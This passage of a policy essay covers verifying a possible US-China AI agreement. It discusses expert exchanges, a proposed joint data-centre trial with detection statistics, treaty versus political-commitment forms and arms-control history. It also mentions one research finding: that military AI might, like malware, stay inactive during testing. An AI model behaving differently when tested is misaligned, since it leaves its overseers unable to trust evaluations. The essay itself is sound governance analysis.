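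Industry's consent mattered only in the chemical case, where industry gave it, and the biological case, where industry withheld it. A political opening fits the whole table best, though it is also the easiest factor to find once the outcome is known. Five hand-picked cases are too few to distinguish between five explanations, and they leave out technical projects that ended quietly and few people remember.

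The record better supports the narrower claim that early technical work saves time once leaders decide to negotiate. That could be valuable for AI, because the political opportunity to negotiate after a shock might be short.

Governments may also use technical work to avoid a decision. VEREX was a compromise with states that did not want to negotiate, and the seismologists held their first trial while the Reagan administration opposed a comprehensive ban. An AI working group with no deadline for reporting to political leaders could serve the same purpose.

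### An exchange of experts

Panda and McKeon want technical work on AI verification to go ahead even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. They recommend assembling technical advisers and propose an "expert verification exchange". They complain that people who design AI verification and people who have worked on nuclear weapons talk to each other too little, even though the latter know what happens when an instrument has to fit into a treaty.

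Such an exchange could be useful even if only Americans took part. Someone who worked on the INF Treaty might ask an engineer what inspectors should do if a power sensor fails for six hours, or who may open its case. The engineer could explain why a complete list of chips would be out of date in two years. But the Geneva experts made progress because each side had to defend its figures against the other's evidence. For the exchange to make that kind of progress on AI, it would need Chinese specialists with some authority to report home.

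Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control research. They argue that diplomats and inspectors are not prepared for military AI because nobody has fully defined the problem. For example, inspectors can't tell from a model's code whether the model will escalate a conflict. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares this problem to malware that stays inactive during testing. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures as an interim tool.

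Several small programmes already connect the two fields. The event at which Wan and colleagues scored past treaties had about 60 participants, including arms control professionals and graduate students. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes a week in the San Francisco Bay Area for the first members of a programme that teaches mid-career national security staff about AI. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents a new initiative whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together.

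These programmes train people and produce ideas, but they don't have the mandate that all five historical efforts had. The verification project that *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends would come closer. It would be inside one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, with a contract for Nvidia to help develop monitoring hardware and possible links to similar work in Britain. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want faster development of verification technology, as a precaution. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the drawbacks.

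### What the United States and China already do together

By late November 2026, neither government had announced a joint test of any AI verification tool. The official dialogue comes closest. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models could bring technical staff together, but Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him saying only that "we also expect" it.

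Unofficial contacts are more developed. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, two participants published proposals in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments would not use the term for different levels of automation. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

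Other meetings have had less to do with verification. In December 2025, American and Chinese experts from outside government met in Vienna to discuss possible cooperation on AI and nuclear energy, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026).

American and Chinese officials have talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and the United States is open to discussing its test sites too. The Chinese side first raised the idea, according to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites*, which relays a CNN report. There is no agreement, and allowing a visit is a much smaller step than allowing measurements. But if Chinese scientists could enter an American weapons laboratory, it would be odd to rule out a visit to a commercial data centre.

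Scepticism remains on both sides. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, sees continued interest in cooperation in Washington under either party. But Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* lists verification and a lack of trust among the obstacles to anything deeper. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls separate work in each country "modest and pragmatic". The chemical inspections began this way, with governments rehearsing at home and comparing results. American and Chinese laboratories could do the same if they agreed on a common test beforehand.

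Choosing participants would take some care, since mismatched delegations hampered the 2024 Geneva talks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing more scientists into unofficial and semi-official dialogues and offers Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center as an organiser. On the Chinese side, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a joint AI safety initiative by researchers from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

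### A joint trial at two data centres

The two governments could adapt the 1988 experiment to AI by measuring known computing jobs at one data centre in each country. The trial would test part of Daley's arrangement, but not the search for undeclared data centres, because both sites would be known.

Each host would set aside about 1,000 chips, with no customers' data on them, for 60 days. Both sites could begin with the same model of chip, possibly Nvidia's H200, since VOA reports that Washington has allowed some sales to China under licence. A second round should use Chinese chips, because results from one type of hardware might not hold for another. The company that owned each site would have to consent, and its engineers should help write the access rules, as chemical manufacturers did.

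The host would declare the number of chips and every connection to the outside. A day in advance, it would list each job's start and finish times, whether it was training or inference, and how much computation it would use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that monitoring devices in a data centre could support claims about a training run's total computation, amount of data and number of model parameters. The declaration could include those figures so that the trial tested them too.

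To make the trial realistic, the host would also run jobs that it had not declared. Suppose that hidden training took place in 40 of the 240 six-hour periods in the 60 days, chosen at random. A referee from a third country would keep the list of those periods in a sealed envelope. The host might make its violations easy to find if it wanted an agreement, or impossible to find if it didn't, so each government should design how the training is hidden in 20 of the 40 periods.

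Visiting specialists would fit current sensors to the chips' power supplies and record hashes of the traffic leaving the cluster. They would also choose some declared jobs at random for the host to repeat. The raw readings would stay in a room with two locks, one for each government. Software that both sides had read would label each period "consistent" or "inconsistent" within 48 hours. The visitors would see those answers, and the referee could open the readings only to settle a dispute. Afterwards, the two governments would publish the numbers of violations caught, violations missed and false alarms.

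They would have to define failure before the trial started. One possible rule is that the system fails if it misses more than three of the 40 violations. The table gives the chance of passing for different true detection rates, assuming each violation is an independent test.

| True detection rate | Chance of catching at least 37 of 40 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 98% | 99% |

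A poor system would therefore almost certainly fail, and a very good one would nearly always pass. A system that caught 90% would have slightly less than an even chance of passing, so governments that considered 90% good enough would need a more lenient rule or a longer trial.

The total could hide a serious weakness. If all three missed violations used the same disguise, a real cheater would use only that one. Before accepting the result, the two sides should retest any disguise that worked.

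They would also need a limit on false alarms, because each one could become a diplomatic incident. For example, they could test the system on 200 honest periods and fail it if it raised more than four false alarms. A system with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have only about a 3% chance of passing.

Whatever its statistical results, the trial should count as a failure if the host refused access it had promised, if answers regularly came too late to be useful, or if the visitors learned anything not on the agreed list. The governments could separately study how spies might try to break into the equipment, using invented secrets at a neutral site.

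Both governments should agree from the start that if a later trial contradicts the first, each side will share the data within a fixed time and they will repeat the measurement jointly. In 1958 American officials had a proposal for joint underground tests with Britain and the Soviet Union to settle the seismic question, but the superpowers did not measure an explosion together until thirty years later.

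## Whether an agreement must be legally binding

Two governments could run a 60-day trial at two data centres under an exchange of letters. Letters would hardly be enough for a permanent system, because foreign inspectors would work inside private companies for years, and a company doesn't have to obey a promise between presidents unless a law requires it to.

Under international law, an agreement is binding if the governments meant it to create legal obligations, whatever title they gave it. American law divides binding agreements into treaties, which need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and executive agreements, which a president makes either alone or with the approval of both houses of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*. Other countries can legally hold the United States to either kind, but not to a political commitment,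 even one signed by two presidents.

### What legal force adds

Inspectors probably gain the most from a binding agreement. New START's protocol gave American and Russian inspectors much the same immunity as diplomats, so the host could not arrest them. It was detailed enough to specify that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* recounts. An American engineer copying power records in a Chinese data centre under an informal understanding would have no such immunity. China's counter-espionage law has covered data related to national security since 2023, and a prosecutor might decide that the power records qualified.

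A legally binding agreement can also apply to companies, though often only through a separate domestic law. Many treaties and executive agreements are not "self-executing", meaning American courts can't enforce them until Congress passes implementing legislation. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and international inspections of American commercial plants began only in 2000. The act lets the government obtain a warrant if a plant's owner refuses entry. An AI agreement would need a similar law before inspectors could count on getting into an unwilling company's data centre.

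A binding agreement usually requires notice before a party leaves. The INF Treaty required six months and New START three. For AI, even three months' warning could matter, since the forbidden run in the earlier calculation takes 90 days.

The last benefit is that governments lose more by leaving or cheating. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), argue that a government that breaks a legal promise damages its reputation for keeping others. Officials, courts and legislators at home can also cite the legal obligation when they want their government to comply. Abbott and Snidal think "hard" law is worth the trouble when cooperation would bring large benefits but cheating is tempting and does serious harm.

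They treat hardness as a matter of degree. An agreement can be binding, precise, and enforced or interpreted by a third party, or have any of these qualities without the others. A treaty that obliges states to "promote safe AI" would be binding but too vague to be much use to an inspector. An unsigned list of chip types and reporting deadlines would be precise but wouldn't bind anyone.

### What it costs

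Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) starts from the fact that no court can force a great power to keep a treaty. Both treaties and informal promises depend on how the other side will respond. In Lipson's view, a treaty adds a more public and more serious pledge of the government's reputation. Governments that want to act quickly, avoid ratification, keep something quiet or change the terms later may reasonably choose an informal agreement instead.

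The end of the Cuban Missile Crisis is one of his examples. Kennedy and Khrushchev reached their bargain in days through letters and private messages. It included an American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Kennedy insisted on keeping that promise secret and could never have sent it to the Senate.

For the United States, the biggest drawback of a legally binding treaty is that it needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, but New START by only 71 to 26, more than eight months after Obama signed it and after he had promised about $85 billion for nuclear weapons facilities and programmes. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban by 51 votes to 48. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats after the November 2026 midterms. If every senator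 voted, an AI treaty with unanimous Democratic support would still need 11 Republicans.

A ratified treaty is also hard to change. A commission with the power to revise thresholds and chip lists would help, but a senator asked to approve the treaty might object to giving up control over them.

### Five agreements and how they ended

If legal force made agreements last, the binding ones ought to have outlived the others.

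| Agreement | Legal form | Verification | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Ratified treaty, in force June 1988 | On-site inspections until 2001, then each side's own intelligence | The United States withdrew in August 2019 |
| New START | Ratified treaty, in force February 2011 | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges, notifications | Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
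| SALT II | Treaty signed in June 1979, never ratified | National technical means | The United States exceeded a limit in November 1986 |
| Presidential initiatives | Parallel announcements in September and October 1991 | None | No formal end, but doubts about Russian compliance |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment of July 2015 | IAEA inspections and continuous monitoring | The United States left in May 2018 |

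The ratified treaties lasted longest. The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years and led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles. But its negotiators had limited inspections to 13 years, so they had ended well before the dispute over a Russian missile that led the United States to withdraw. Trump gave the six months' notice the treaty required and did not ask the Senate, which had approved the treaty almost unanimously. His officials cited both the Russian missile and China, which was not a party and had built many weapons of the banned range.

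New START's legal force did little to protect its inspections. The two governments paused them by agreement in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never restarted them. Russia gave formal notice of suspension on 28 February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Putin's conditions for resuming had little to do with the treaty. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and he wanted France and Britain included in arms control talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response.

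Yet both countries indicated they were staying within the numerical limits, and Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) found no evidence of large-scale breaches. For its last three years, the treaty therefore worked much like an informal understanding. Its text allowed only one extension, which Biden and Putin had used in 2021. Russia proposed that both sides voluntarily keep to the limits for another year. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Trump first said this sounded "like a good idea", then told an interviewer "if it expires, it expires". The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Trump thought China should join a new treaty but was willing to make a deal with Russia alone.

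SALT II never had legal force as a ratified treaty, but it influenced both arsenals for seven years. Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put it aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it, yet in 1982 he promised not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and in 1985 he retired a missile submarine to stay within its limits. He gave up the policy in 1986, citing Soviet violations, and that November the United States exceeded one of the limits by deploying another bomber with cruise missiles. Ratification would have required the Soviet Union to cut its missile launchers and bombers from about 2,500, the number it had when it signed, to 2,250, which it never did.

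On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced, without a treaty, that the United States would bring home its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons within about a year, faster than under any treaty. But they never agreed on inspections. American officials later said Russia had not kept all its promises, and outsiders still can't count Russia's remaining short-range weapons.

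The Iran deal had much stronger verification, but the United States left it after less than three years. The State Department had told Congress that the deal was not a treaty and was "not a signed document". Trump could therefore leave without notice, even though the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them for about a year after the United States left.

The Iran deal depended on a continuing exchange in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Bush and Gorbachev, by contrast, each announced steps they already wanted to take, partly because they feared for the safety of nuclear weapons in a disintegrating Soviet Union. Neither had much to gain by reversing those steps. A promise to share AI incident reports might survive for the same reason. A promise to hold back training in return for access to chips would be more like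 the Iran deal, and a new president might end it just as easily.

A treaty with Iran would have been harder to leave than the 2015 nuclear deal, which was a political commitment, but Barack Obama could not have ratified one. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal, and the other 42 were enough to block it. A treaty would have needed 67 senators in favour. Comparing how long treaties and political commitments last therefore partly means comparing agreements that had broad support with agreements that did not.

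### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé, then a strategist at RAND, argued in his 1961 article *After Detection—What?* that a government would comply with an agreement only if it feared what others would do after catching a violation. People designing inspection systems had assumed that the expectation of being caught was enough. Iklé thought the victims of a violation might do very little, because the evidence might be ambiguous enough for politicians to explain away, the victims' allies might disagree, and rearmament would cost money. He also thought world opinion was unlikely to change the mind of a government that had already accepted the risk of breaking its word.

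Two disputes with Moscow test his argument well because they lasted almost the same length of time. In July 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one further inland could help direct missile defences. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. American officials raised the matter for years, and in 1988 said they would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty until Moscow put it right. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the radar, and a month later he admitted that it had violated the treaty.

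The second dispute concerned the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to American intelligence, Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, apparently so that the tests would look permissible. Washington raised the issue privately in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty the following year. Russia at first denied having any such missile. It later acknowledged the 9M729 but gave its range as 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of violations, including placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

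The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling anything. The United States also blacklisted two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own. It left the treaty in August 2019 and sixteen days later tested a ground-launched missile that flew farther than the treaty had allowed. The remedy of withdrawal freed the United States from the ban but did not restore the ban, and Russia kept the 9M729.

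Each dispute took a little over six years from the first American discovery or complaint to the outcome. Both treaties were legally binding, so legal force can't explain why one violation ended and the other didn't. A breach of the ABM rule was easier to prove, because a satellite photograph could show where the radar stood, whereas Washington could prove the missile's range only by revealing intelligence. The radar was also unfinished, so giving it up was a smaller sacrifice for Moscow than scrapping missiles its army had already deployed. Gorbachev also badly wanted better relations with Washington, while Putin by 2019 had less to gain from them.

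Settling a dispute over six years would be useless for AI. At the threefold annual rate of improvement used earlier, the computation needed for a given result would fall by a factor of 729 in that time. This speed is a strong reason to agree on the response beforehand, as Daley proposes.

The Iran deal had the best design of this kind. A binding UN Security Council resolution attached to the deal let any participant that complained of serious violations restore UN sanctions in 30 days, unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so nobody could use a veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025 and held that sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China disputed this. The United States had tried to use the same power in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving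 the deal. A country that leaves even a political commitment can therefore lose useful legal rights if the agreement has them attached.

Washington and Beijing could make trade benefits lapse in the same way. For example, American licences for chip exports to China might expire every 60 days unless both governments confirmed that inspections were going ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use trade more forcefully. He expects Beijing to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual deal. Such pressure might also deter violations later, but it would hurt American companies too, and a government might hesitate for the reasons Iklé gave.

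### How the United States could bind itself

The United States can make a binding agreement without a treaty, even if the Senate makes a treaty a "non-starter", as Jeremie Harris told Shapira. Both houses of Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on missiles, part of SALT I, by joint resolution. A Justice Department opinion, reproduced on Louisiana State University's Medical and Public Health Law Site, concludes that Congress can also use a joint resolution to authorize a president to modify an existing arms control treaty substantially.

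Approval by both houses requires a majority in the House of Representatives and, in practice, 60 senators to overcome a filibuster. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, an agreement would need four Republican votes instead of the 11 needed for a treaty. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60. If the president opposed it, Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto, although no foreign agreement is likely to get that far without the president's support.

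Presidents have less freedom to act alone on weapons. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as amended, bars any action under an act of Congress that would "obligate" the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the president uses the treaty power or obtains further legislation. Congress added the words about military significance in 1994. Before then, the law covered any limit, however small.

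Whether this restriction would cover an AI agreement depends on what the agreement promises. The U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* defines arms control broadly, to include the verification and limitation of "armaments of all kinds". But a commercial language model is not obviously an armament, even if the armed forces also use it. Daley's arrangement would mostly require notice and monitoring and would not cap what the United States could train, so a president would have a good argument that the restriction did not apply. The argument would be much weaker for a ban on all training above 10^24 FLOP, because the ban would stop the Pentagon from training a large model of its own, and opponents could easily call that limit militarily significant.

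A president could also avoid the word "obligate" by making only a political commitment, or claim to be acting under constitutional powers instead of an act of Congress. The Senate might object to either. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Related Issues Concerning International Security Agreements* notes that major security promises, such as a duty to defend an ally, have traditionally been treaties, while governments handle technical matters like basing rights less formally. When approving past arms treaties, senators have said they expect militarily significant limits to be submitted as treaties too. Courts tend to avoid such disputes between the branches, so Congress might still refuse to fund inspections even if the president had the better legal argument.

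A more basic difficulty with acting alone is that AI companies, not the government, own their chips. Bush could order the army to bring its nuclear artillery shells home because the government owned them. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an order, under a Korean War-era law on defence production, requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. This was close to the American half of Daley's scheme, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

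An executive order can work fast. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, reportedly giving the company as little as ninety minutes to comply, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Access returned nineteen days later. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that only legislation would bind the next administration as well as this one.

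The two countries could also pass matching national laws without making any promise to each other. That would bind companies and avoid a treaty vote, but each government would have to take the other's word that it was enforcing its law. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of recent proposals, suggests combining a treaty that sets a compute threshold with audits overseen by a network of AI safety institutes.

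| Form | American approval | What it could do for Daley's arrangement | How a later president could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Give inspectors rights and set a notice period | By giving notice, as Trump did with the INF Treaty |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | Both houses, in practice with 60 senators | The same, with companies' duties in the same bill | By giving notice, but repealing the domestic law would take another vote |
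| Matching national laws | The same | Make companies keep records and report to their own government | Only with Congress, though enforcement could weaken |
| Political commitment | The president alone | Start notifications and trials | At any time |

### How China would bind itself

China has no equivalent of the two-thirds rule. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it is very unlikely to resist the leadership, so ratification would probably be easy if Xi wanted an agreement. Americans would worry more about whether China kept complying afterwards, because it has no independent courts or opposition party to expose a government that quietly stopped.

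Chinese regulators can bind companies quickly through administrative rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, over a year before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States ratified first and adopted its domestic rules late. China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to services offered to the public and exempt research a company keeps to itself. A laboratory could therefore train a very large model without being covered by them, so Daley's arrangement would need a new regulation with its own threshold and record-keeping rules.

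A State Council regulation might still leave out the armed forces, whose rules are made by the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs. An agreement that covered military data centres would also need orders from the Commission, and American negotiators should ask for those orders specifically. Otherwise a Chinese ministry could promise access to data centres in good faith, but its promise would not cover the military ones, which would worry Washington most.

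The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that China has never joined an agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms. This may be only weak evidence of its attitude to legal commitments in general. China does accept international inspections of its chemical plants. Its nuclear arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and the limits on offer would have kept it smaller.

### The White House accord

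The weakest form of commitment now in use doesn't involve China. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* (IANS) sets out its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

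These measures are sensible, and an international agreement could use them. But the auditors report to the company's board, so the US and Chinese governments might not learn what they found. A company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would violate the accord, but that violation would not be illegal.

Connor Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, where the law required each agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he finds that the accord fails that standard. It says that its signers "believe" each company "should" act, and Martin says a government lawyer would strike out those words because nobody could prove a breach. The firmest promise he finds is that the companies "will meet regularly" to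 set standards. He also thinks the accord doesn't change the companies' commercial incentives to race.

Martin is slightly too harsh about the wording. According to the closing lines, which IANS quotes, the companies "are committed to doing this". A company that made such a promise publicly and ignored it might face a complaint for deceiving its customers. The document also includes the possibility that governments may later turn the steps into law. But Trump himself called the accord "morally binding", and a Chinese official would be unwise to give up anything in return for a merely moral commitment.

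### Matching the form to the promise

The parts of Daley's arrangement can take different legal forms. The two presidents could start exchanging notices of large training runs under a political commitment, since each government can send a message without anyone's permission. For the notices to be accurate, national laws must require companies to supply the information. Visits by foreign specialists need a binding agreement that gives the specialists rights and immunities, and in the United States, approval by both houses of Congress looks like the most realistic way to get one.

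The people who support starting informally include some who want little more than that, such as the Brookings writers who favour technical exchange without binding commitments. Lee argues for it on grounds of urgency in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, because a comprehensive agreement could take years and an emergency channel may be the minimum that governments can agree on now. Abbott and Snidal would add that governments learn from a soft agreement what a hard one should contain. The Institute for Law & AI expects that a serious incident or a sudden jump in AI capabilities could persuade states to move from informal to binding agreements.

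Governments that start with a non-binding commitment might also never agree to inspections. Bush and Gorbachev meant to follow their announcements with further talks, but 35 years later no inspector has checked the weapons they covered. To avoid this, Washington and Beijing could agree that their exchange of notices will lapse after two years unless they have signed rules on access. The deadline would put pressure on both governments to negotiate, but if they missed it, they would lose the notices as well.

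## What keeps a verification institution working for decades

If Washington and Beijing agreed on rules of access, inspections would have to continue long after both presidents had left office, and many international organisations don't last that long. An inspectorate needs salaries, training and equipment, and a host that still lets its inspectors in.

### How often international organisations die

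*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had died. Governments had dissolved some, merged or replaced others, and let 48 become inactive. The dead organisations had lasted 23 years on average.

Other things being equal, technical and scientific organisations were about half as likely as economic ones to end in a given year without a merger or a successor, while security organisations were about 1.8 times as likely as economic ones. Only two of the 19 technical bodies that existed in 1914 ended during the First World War or the decade after it, but both security bodies did. An AI inspectorate would do technical work on a security problem, so it is hard to say which group it would resemble, though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni puts disarmament bodies in the security group.

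Staff numbers also seem to matter. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, examined 150 organisations, 36 of which had died by 2014. Those with more than 50 permanent staff were between a tenth and a quarter as likely to die as smaller ones, depending on the period studied. Only four large organisations died. Three, including the League of Nations, ended after upheavals on the scale of the Second World War or the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, is a more relevant warning for AI, because it dissolved when computing policy was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it.

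The effect of staff size on survival may be smaller than it looks. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 organisations, and most of those with missing numbers had failed. They counted an organisation as small if nothing in the literature suggested a large staff, so they may have misclassified some forgotten ones. Governments also hire more people for organisations they already want to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra leave open whether a larger staff helps an organisation survive. They also found that clauses allowing amendment or withdrawal made no measurable difference to survival, although negotiators work hard on them.

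An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She counted one as alive if it was active and its members traded at least as much as a standard economic model predicted. About 52% were alive, 10% were dead, and 38% were "zombies" that stayed open without making progress. Gray attributes the difference mainly to the quality of the staff and their freedom to act. For example, the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM struggled to fill senior posts as its host city, Georgetown in Guyana, became poorer and more dangerous.

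These studies are of limited use for predicting the fate of an inspectorate. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out organisations with only two members and those created by other organisations, which excluded the American-Soviet treaty commissions and the UN's inspectors in Iraq. She did not test the effect of budgets or voting rules, because she could not compare them fairly over two centuries. None of the three studies measured whether inspectors got into the buildings they needed to see. The histories of individual inspectorates are more useful for that.

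### How the IAEA's powers grew

The IAEA's Statute, in force since July 1957, gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only for projects and materials that a state had agreed to put under safeguards. At first these were single reactors and shipments. In 1971, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force, the agency's Board approved a model agreement that covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. In routine inspections, however, inspectors mostly went to agreed points in declared buildings.

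Iraq took advantage of this. Inspectors regularly checked the declared fuel at its Tuwaitha nuclear centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret enrichment programme in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

The agency then looked for ways to find undeclared activity elsewhere. Its lawyers divided the possible measures into those the existing agreements allowed and those that needed new consent.

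| Power | Date | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Special inspections of undeclared places | Board confirmed the right in 1992 | None, because existing agreements included it |
| Design information as soon as a state decides to build a plant | 1992 | Each state, through a change to its technical arrangements |
| Environmental samples at sites inspectors already visited | 1995 | None |
| Wider declarations, and access to more buildings at short notice | Additional Protocol, 1997 | Each state, through a new legal agreement |

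Environmental sampling was the most valuable power that needed no new agreement. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles that show what kind of nuclear work took place there. The agency could adopt the technique because its agreements specified what inspectors had to establish without listing every instrument they could use.

The agency's legal right to carry out special inspections was less useful, because it had no means of forcing its way in. In 1992 its measurements suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two waste sites. North Korea refused, then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

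More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and applied it for two periods, the second of which ended in February 2021. Inspectors may therefore lack powers that depend on each state's consent in the country where they most need them.

Every IAEA member must pay an assessed share of the regular budget, and a country that falls two years behind can lose its vote. The budget was a little over €400 million a year in the mid-2020s, and nuclear verification took a bit less than 40% of it. The agency had about 2,500 staff, fewer than 300 of them inspectors. Assessed funding kept the agency going through many political disputes, but it did not guarantee growth. From the mid-1980s until 2003, governments held the budget roughly flat after inflation, even as the agency's work increased. The agency came to depend on voluntary contributions,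 especially from the United States.

### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA is healthy by most of the measures in the survival studies, yet it can't do its main job in Iran. On 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States later joined the attacks, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

By November 2025, inspectors had returned to several sites that the attacks had not damaged, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities. That month, the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty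 years.

The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). At 60%, that would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in November 2026 that it had been unable to track the stockpile for about 18 months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

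Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but attacks on Iran prevented the visit. Libnanews reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. This gap in the evidence doesn't prove that Iran has diverted anything.

Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has said that inspectors can't enter the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met. More money or better-trained inspectors would not solve this problem. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) advises governments to distinguish this kind of political obstacle from a shortage of staff or skills before trying to reform an organisation.

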